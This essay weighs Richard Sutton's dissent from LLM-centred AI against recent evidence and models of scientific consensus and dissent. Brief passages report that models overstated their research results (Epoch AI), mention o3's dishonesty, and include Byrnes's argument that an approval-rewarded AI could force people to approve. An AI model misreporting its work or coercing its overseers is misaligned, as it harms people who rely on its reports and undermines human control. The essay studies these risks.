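These results are both novel and good. Sutton can consistently reply that he had already exempted mathematics in September 2025, and that a proof checker is the kind of evaluator he says discovery needs. But with this reply he concedes much of his argument about where to start. If a model that began with human text can settle problems that mathematicians had failed to solve, the text didn't prevent the discovery.

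It is harder to establish how much reinforcement learning contributed. We can't tell from the proofs, because both kinds of training shape the same weights. According to Patel, each needed the other. The missing comparison is with a mathematical AlphaZero, a network that starts blank and learns using a proof checker and the same amount of computation, which might do better. So the proofs show that human text is a workable starting point, but not that it is the best one.

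ARC-AGI-3 is a better test of Sutton's remaining claim because it puts a system in unfamiliar interactive environments where the system must find out what its actions do. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve every environment, but leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). He reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

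This is hard to reconcile with the view that LLMs can't learn the consequences of their actions. But the environments are small and designed by people, and because its weights are fixed, a model has to keep whatever it learns about them in its context. The thirty-point gap between the two setups also gives Brooks some support, since part of the perfect score came from how people arranged the test.

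AI models have done less well at research where good ideas can't be identified automatically. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but the method wasn't new to them. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI found that models doing research tasks reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work.

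That last finding fits Sutton's account closely, because the models generate ideas but judge them badly. It doesn't follow that human text is to blame, since an agent that learned only from its own experience would also need a way to tell which research ideas were good.

### What Sutton's own route has produced

A network that keeps learning can fail in two ways. The first is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when it learns something new. Javed told Sequoia Capital that updating a whole model on a single example severely damages what it has already learned, which is why Cursor combines examples from many users before each update. The second is loss of plasticity, where the network gradually becomes unable to learn new things.

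Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, including Sutton, demonstrated the second problem in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024). They kept training networks as the task changed, both on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and on reinforcement learning problems. With standard methods, the networks gradually lost plasticity until they learned no better than a shallow network, which lacks the many layers that define deep learning. This happened across a wide range of network designs and learning algorithms.

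Their remedy is continual backprop. Ordinary backpropagation, the standard way of working out how to change each weight, starts with small random weights, and training gradually reduces their variety. Continual backprop differs only in that it occasionally picks a little-used unit and gives it new random weights. Sutton thinks of the new units as seeds, which further training then tests.

New units keep a network able to learn, but they don't protect what it has already learned. To protect that learning, Sutton wants every weight to have its own step size, which the network also learns. Most weights would then have tiny step sizes and hardly change when a new example arrives. This is why he calls forgetting "totally curable".

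The idea goes back to IDBD, an algorithm he published in 1992. It stores a number β for each weight and sets the step size to α = e^β, so adding 0.05 to β raises the step size by about 5%. If successive errors keep pushing a weight the same way, its step size was too small and IDBD raises it, but if they push the weight back and forth, IDBD lowers it. *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning* (2024) contrasts this with Adam and RMSProp, two widely used methods that adjust step sizes by a rule of thumb, whereas IDBD adjusts them to reduce the network's error. In a small test problem where some of the correct weights kept flipping and others stayed constant, IDBD learned to keep step sizes high only for the ones that flipped.

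Sutton and Javed announced Oak Lab in July 2026, and its first research post introduced NetworkIDBD, a version of IDBD for neural networks. According to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack to build his own AI* (2026), it learned the real pattern in noisy data, while the standard method also learned the noise. The article gives no scores or network sizes, so it doesn't show whether the method would work at the scale of an LLM. Javed thinks it could. He told Sequoia Capital that developers couldn't add these algorithms to an existing model but could use them to train a new foundation model from scratch. If he is right, developers would need to replace the learning algorithm but could still train on human text.

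Most of the larger design, OaK, has not been built. According to the abstract of *The Oak Architecture*, Sutton's talk at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, the agent builds its own abstractions in five steps. For example, an agent that arranges meetings might notice that it is useful to have a client on the phone, set itself the task of getting one on the phone, learn how to do it, learn what usually happens next, and then use this knowledge to plan. It would repeat the process with larger and larger abstractions.

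BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (2026) reported that Oak Lab's "holy grail" is an agent with a trillion parameters (adjustable numbers such as weights) that learns and plans on 20 watts. Brooks had cited 20 watts for the human brain in 2019, when he complained that self-driving cars needed about 2,500 watts for computation. Javed told Sequoia Capital that the target is impossible with current technology, because just holding a trillion parameters in memory would probably take more than 20 watts. He expects it to become possible in five to ten years.

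Sutton argued that efficiency doubles every eighteen months, or improves about a hundredfold in ten years, so an agent running on 2,000 watts today would eventually need only 20. After five years the improvement would be only about tenfold. Brooks had warned that some computer architects already saw the doubling time for a single chip approaching twenty years, which would mean an improvement of about 40% in a decade. Javed believes an agent with the right algorithm could already run on less than 2,000 watts, but he pointed to no agent that does. Loss of plasticity has been demonstrated, but the 20-watt agent still depends on hoped-for advances in both algorithms and hardware.

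At a conference in China in July 2026, Sutton acknowledged that OaK can't be built yet and said that general intelligence might take five, ten or twenty years, according to Hu Hanyan (2026), in *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton*. He also put the chance of people reaching a deep understanding of intelligence at 10% by 2030 and 50% by 2040, according to Jin Yezi (2026), in *When will the ChatGPT moment of the "era of experience" arrive?*, which covered the same conference.

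## When should a researcher act against the field's consensus?

On those odds, Sutton could easily spend another decade or more out of step with his field, which he is used to. When he joined the University of Alberta in 2003, he had cancer and AI was in a winter, a period when funding and interest dry up. He told Sequoia Capital that he had expected for several years to die, then went into another remission and decided he might as well get another job. He has since wondered why he kept doing research when he thought he had only months left. He thought it was probably habit, citing a saying he believes is Benjamin Franklin's, that people do things out of either habit or vanity.

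This answer matters to anyone who takes Sutton as a model. If he would have carried on whether or not the evidence was good, we can learn little about the evidence from his persistence.

### Sutton's method and his record

Besides persisting, Sutton compares the field with an older view of the mind, and he calls the field weird by that standard. He told Sequoia Capital that people used to take it for granted that a mind learns, has goals and perceives, and that it acts from moment to moment while also thinking at a higher level. This comparison is a reasonable check against fashion, because those older thinkers had no stake in current products. But it is a loose check, because a researcher can find a tradition to support almost anything. The idea that thinking consists of manipulating symbols, for example, also has a long history.

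He also builds the alternative himself, which is the habit most worth copying because it means running experiments that could prove him wrong. In 2022 he set out the Alberta Plan for AI Research, which breaks his general ideas into twelve steps. Step two is continual deep learning, which he considers almost the most important because it would let an agent keep its model of the world up to date. The later steps are about how an agent finds useful abstractions.

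TD-Gammon is Sutton's best example of having "occasionally" been proved right, partly because someone else built it. He told Patel that AlphaGo was in some sense just a much larger version of TD-Gammon with a better search, though he added that AlphaGo didn't use TD learning and AlphaZero did. Sutton was also on the winning side of an older argument. Researchers used to call search and learning "weak" methods and systems full of human knowledge "strong" ones, and he had always favored the weak ones.

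Sutton's surprise at how well LLMs handle language counts against him, even though few others expected it, because he is now predicting the future of the systems he misjudged. He told Patel that language had "seemed different", but LLMs were a victory for learning over hand-written rules, so his own principle gave him reason to expect their success.

Having occasionally been proved right is weak evidence of good judgement. Suppose a researcher takes ten minority positions over a career and has a one-in-ten chance of being right about each. The chance of being right at least once is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. For a researcher with much better judgement, who has a three-in-ten chance each time, it is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. Both can probably say truthfully that they have occasionally been proved right, so hearing this from a researcher multiplies the odds that they are the better judge by only 0.97/0.65,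 or about 1.5.

We choose whom to listen to after we know whose ideas worked. Podcasters interview Turing Award winners, but rarely people who spent thirty years on an idea that failed. To find out whether holding out against a consensus is a good policy, we would need a list of everyone who did so, made before anyone knew the outcomes.

Prestige can mislead people on the dissenting side too. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of LLMs, wrote *Game over for pure LLMs* in response to a tweet summarising Sutton's interview. He had been about to attack "The Bitter Lesson" as overstated and fatally flawed in a talk at the Royal Society. Now he declared that if the LLM camp had lost Sutton, the game was over, and he named Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis as others who had come round. But Sutton had held his main ideas for decades, so he hadn't changed his mind, and the tweet contained no new evidence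 about LLMs. Marcus also acknowledges that he and Sutton disagree about the remedy. If Sutton's name were enough to settle the question of LLMs, Marcus ought to give up his own remedy too, because he favours innate constraints and methods that combine neural networks with explicit symbols, which is close to what Sutton's essay warns against.

### What a consensus is worth as evidence

Agreement among many people is weaker evidence than it looks if they have been copying one another. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, explains this with a bag of red and blue marbles. Each person privately draws three, hears what earlier people have announced, and then announces which colour is more common in the bag. Suppose you are fourth, the first three people have all said red, and you draw two blues and a red. The first person must have drawn at least two reds, which already cancels or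 outweighs your own draw. The second announcement adds a little evidence, and the third adds almost none, because that person would have said red anyway. So you say red, and so does everyone after you. A hundred people can agree because of one or two draws, even though each of them has reasoned correctly.

Experiments with people largely confirm this for groups. They also show that someone who ignores the others and announces their own draw helps everyone who comes later. But when subjects had to pay for a private draw, they paid too often, which suggests people overrate what they have seen for themselves.

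Similarly, when a doctoral student joins LLM research because that is where the jobs are, the majority grows by one, but nobody has learned anything new about LLMs.

Incentives can also keep a consensus in place. Javed told Sequoia Capital that the field is stuck in a local minimum, where every small change makes things worse even though a larger one could make them better. He thinks a new kind of learning algorithm will almost certainly perform worse than today's before it performs better, and that the big laboratories are too "locked into a product" to accept that.

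A laboratory can investigate an idea without selling it, even if a company would plausibly hesitate to replace a successful model with a worse one. Javed's argument also can't be used to tell a promising idea from a bad one, since both perform badly at first. He mentioned that many researchers had explored related ideas between 2016 and 2018, in more limited settings. If they moved on, LLMs may have drawn them away, or the ideas may not have been working. He and Sutton also had an interest in the matter, as they had talked to their interviewers about investment that day.

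Researchers also have good reasons to trust a consensus. Zollman notes that a group can stay wrong forever only if nobody finds evidence strong enough to outweigh the majority view. LLMs have produced plenty of strong public evidence. Competing companies and outsiders run them on the same tests, and a computer can check the proofs they write. Anyone who denied in December 2026 that LLMs can do original mathematics would be disputing results that other people can verify.

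The belief that LLMs are the best foundation for more general AI has much weaker support than claims about what LLMs can do, because few people have tried the alternatives on a similar scale. Sutton rejects this part of the consensus, so the number of people who disagree with him counts for less than it would if he were disputing those claims.

### Believing one thing and working on another

A researcher who thinks the majority is probably right doesn't have to join it. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990) imagined chemists in 1787 choosing between two theories of burning. Based on the evidence, the old phlogiston theory scores 0.51 and Lavoisier's new chemistry scores 0.49. If every chemist works on the better-supported theory, they all work on phlogiston until an experiment reverses the scores, and then they all switch. Anyone in charge of the community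 would want some chemists working on each theory.

Kitcher separates believing a theory from pursuing it. A scientist who cares only about whether her own beliefs are true has little reason to pursue a theory she thinks is false. She has a better reason if she cares whether anyone in the community finds the answer.

Suppose, to take an invented case, that a field has 100 researchers and two methods. Method A has a 60% chance of success with either 80 or 100 people, because the last 20 add nothing. Method B has a 10% chance with 20 people, and whether it works has nothing to do with whether A works. With everyone on A, the field has a 60% chance. If 20 people move to B, the field fails only if both methods fail, so its chance of success is

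1 − (0.4 × 0.9) = 0.64

Each of those 20 can sensibly think A is six times as likely to work. But the field gains from their leaving only if A's chance stays above about 55.6% without them. If it fell to 55%, the field's chance would be 59.5% and they should go back.

In one version of Kitcher's own model, each extra person adds a little less than the one before. With n people, a method's chance of success is p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is its chance with unlimited staff and k measures how quickly extra people help. He assumes for simplicity that the two methods can't both succeed. The best number to put on the more promising method is then

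n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

where N is the total number of researchers. For p₁ = 0.6, p₂ = 0.1, N = 100 and k = 0.05, this gives 68 people on the better method and 32 on the other.

Kitcher hoped that ambition would help spread researchers across methods. If success brings a prize, and everyone using the winning method has an equal chance of it, a less crowded method can be attractive. But this wouldn't maintain the split in the invented case. The 80 people on A share a 60% chance, or 0.75% each, while the 20 on B have only 0.5% each, so someone seeking the prize would leave B. The field would then need people with other motives, such as the perseverance and personal investment Kitcher mentions. Habit or vanity can also keep people working on a method that the field needs somebody to try, though they are bad reasons to believe in it.

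The claim about prizes is also fragile. Michael Weisberg reports on a project page, *Division of Cognitive Labor*, that he and Ryan Muldoon slightly changed two of the key assumptions and got qualitatively different behaviour. This criticism doesn't apply to the arithmetic of the split, which doesn't depend on prizes.

One person may not be enough to make a neglected method work. Kitcher pointed out that the head of a laboratory can solve this by moving a whole group to it at once. Sutton and Javed plan to hire slowly, and only people who come to share their view. This may help them spread their ideas, since the model in *Challenging the consensus* suggests that a minority with a better solution needs to agree among themselves from the start. But hiring this way also makes it less likely that anyone on the team will notice if the idea is wrong.

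Kitcher's researchers know the odds, whereas Kevin Zollman modelled researchers who have to discover them. They could be doctors choosing between an old drug that works half the time and a new one that is very slightly better. In each round, every doctor gives the drug they currently think is better to 1,000 patients, sees the results of the doctors they are in contact with, and updates their belief using Bayes' rule. If everyone sees the new drug have an unlucky run, they may all go back to the old one, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. If each doctor hears from only two others, someone is more likely to keep using the new drug, so the group learns more slowly but is right more often. Zollman concluded that a community needs transient diversity, meaning disagreement that lasts long enough to test the options properly and then ends.

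Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor's *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) found that restricting communication helps only when the problem is hard. In Zollman's model, the new drug worked 50.1% of the time. With ten doctors, the benefit of poor communication fell below two percentage points when the drug worked 51% of the time, and vanished at 52.5%. With 100 doctors and the original 50.1%, the poorly connected group always got the right answer but took an average of 1,977 rounds, while the fully connected group got it 99.12% of the time and took an average of 20.

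Rosenstock and colleagues found transient diversity useful in every model they discussed, but they thought there were better ways to get it, such as having stubborn or exploratory researchers who keep testing both options while seeing all the data. For a dissenter, this means working on something different while keeping up with what the majority publishes.

Real cases of harm from sharing information too freely are harder to find than one would expect from the models. The usual example is research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in stomach samples from more than 1,000 patients, and on the standard account other researchers then gave up on the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall later won a Nobel Prize for showing that they do. But *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (2021), which used digital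 analysis of texts, disputes that this case shows such harm and suggests that other examples may be hard to find.

The models also leave out part of Sutton's disagreement with his field. *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity?* says the models assume that scientists with the same evidence will agree on how good each approach is. Sutton and Patel looked at the same LLMs and disagreed about what intelligence is, and more data may never settle that question.

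### Deference in alignment research

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, have debated on their own forums whether newcomers should defer to experts. One researcher gave the example of a newcomer, Bob, who asks an expert, Alice, what to work on. She says robustness, meaning getting systems to behave well in unfamiliar conditions. Alice has a detailed picture of what could go wrong and which kind of robustness would help, but Bob gets only her one-word answer. He might have a 1% chance of doing something valuable if he starts a robustness project, but a 50% chance if he works on a problem he has thought through himself, such as discouraging an AI from causing side effects.

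If Bob had to bet on which problem matters more, he should bet on Alice's choice. He should still work on his own problem, unless hers is about fifty times as valuable or she is available to supervise him. Unlike the reason in Kitcher's model, Bob's would hold even if nobody else were working on robustness.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gave bolder advice in an interview for Andrew Ng's online deep learning course. He said to trust your intuitions. One participant in the forum debate thought this was wrong for beginners, who should first defer to experts for about three years. Another replied that three years is long enough to lose sight of your original question. A student whose question has no experts may drift to a nearby one that has doctoral programmes, and learn to think of her original interest as naive. This participant suspected that quantum computing arrived late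 because physicists had told students not to bother with the foundations of quantum mechanics. The first participant wasn't persuaded by the quantum computing example but accepted the risk, and would still bet against any particular beginner's intuition.

Hinton may have been advising his younger self, as one of them suggested. The advice would have worked for him because his intuitions turned out to be good, which is the same problem as with Sutton's "occasionally". Deferring for a few years seems better when there are experts on the question itself. Keeping a notebook, as Sutton does, would help because a student who has written down her original question can return to it.

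A researcher can dissent on one point and agree on another, as Steven Byrnes did in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), his reply to Silver and Sutton's paper about agents that learn from experience. He agreed with them that powerful future AI will in many ways be more like MuZero than like LLMs. But he strongly disagreed that they already know, even in outline, how to make such an AI follow instructions or care about people. If its reward depends on human approval, for instance, it could get more reward by forcing people to approve. Some readers objected that the AI would learn not to try this early in training, when it was still too weak to get away with it.

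Much current alignment research is about LLMs, while Byrnes is betting on a different kind of system. In the later *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, he still described "brain-like" AI as a qualitatively different next generation. The bet can be worthwhile even if he is probably wrong about what comes next. If LLMs remain dominant, a few researchers will have spent years on a problem that didn't arise. But if agents like Sutton's arrive and nobody has worked out how to control them, the consequences will affect everyone.

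### Before acting on a disagreement

A researcher can start by finding the crux, the one claim that would change what they do if it were false. "LLMs are a dead end" is too vague for this. A better crux for Sutton's programme would be the claim that a network trained first on human text cannot keep learning new skills by updating its weights without losing the old ones. If it can, a researcher who wants continual learning has little reason to avoid starting with text. If the disagreement is about what counts as intelligence, experiments may be unable to settle it, and it would be unwise to base a research career on it.

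The next step is to write down what result would change your mind, and by when. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that he hopes to produce a "massively superior" form of continual deep learning in the next couple of years, which means by about 2028, but he didn't say what he would conclude if that didn't happen. A deadline is especially important for anyone who accepts Javed's view that things get worse before they get better, because without one, every failure can be explained as an early stage of success. Byrnes gave a good example in his replies to comments on his post. He guessed that the big companies would soon correct the dishonesty of o3, an OpenAI model, without any new ideas, and then asked whether he was missing something.

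Finally, the decision depends on what would be lost if the researcher is wrong. The field loses whatever the researcher would have added to the majority's method, which may be nothing if thousands of people are already working on it. The researcher can lose much more. In the invented case, method B fails nine times out of ten. A professor with a permanent job can accept those odds, but a doctoral student may end up without a thesis. One solution is to choose a part of the unpopular programme that will be useful even if the rest fails. The experiments on loss of plasticity by Sutton and his colleagues are a good example, because they matter to anyone who wants a network to keep learning, even if nobody ever builds OaK.
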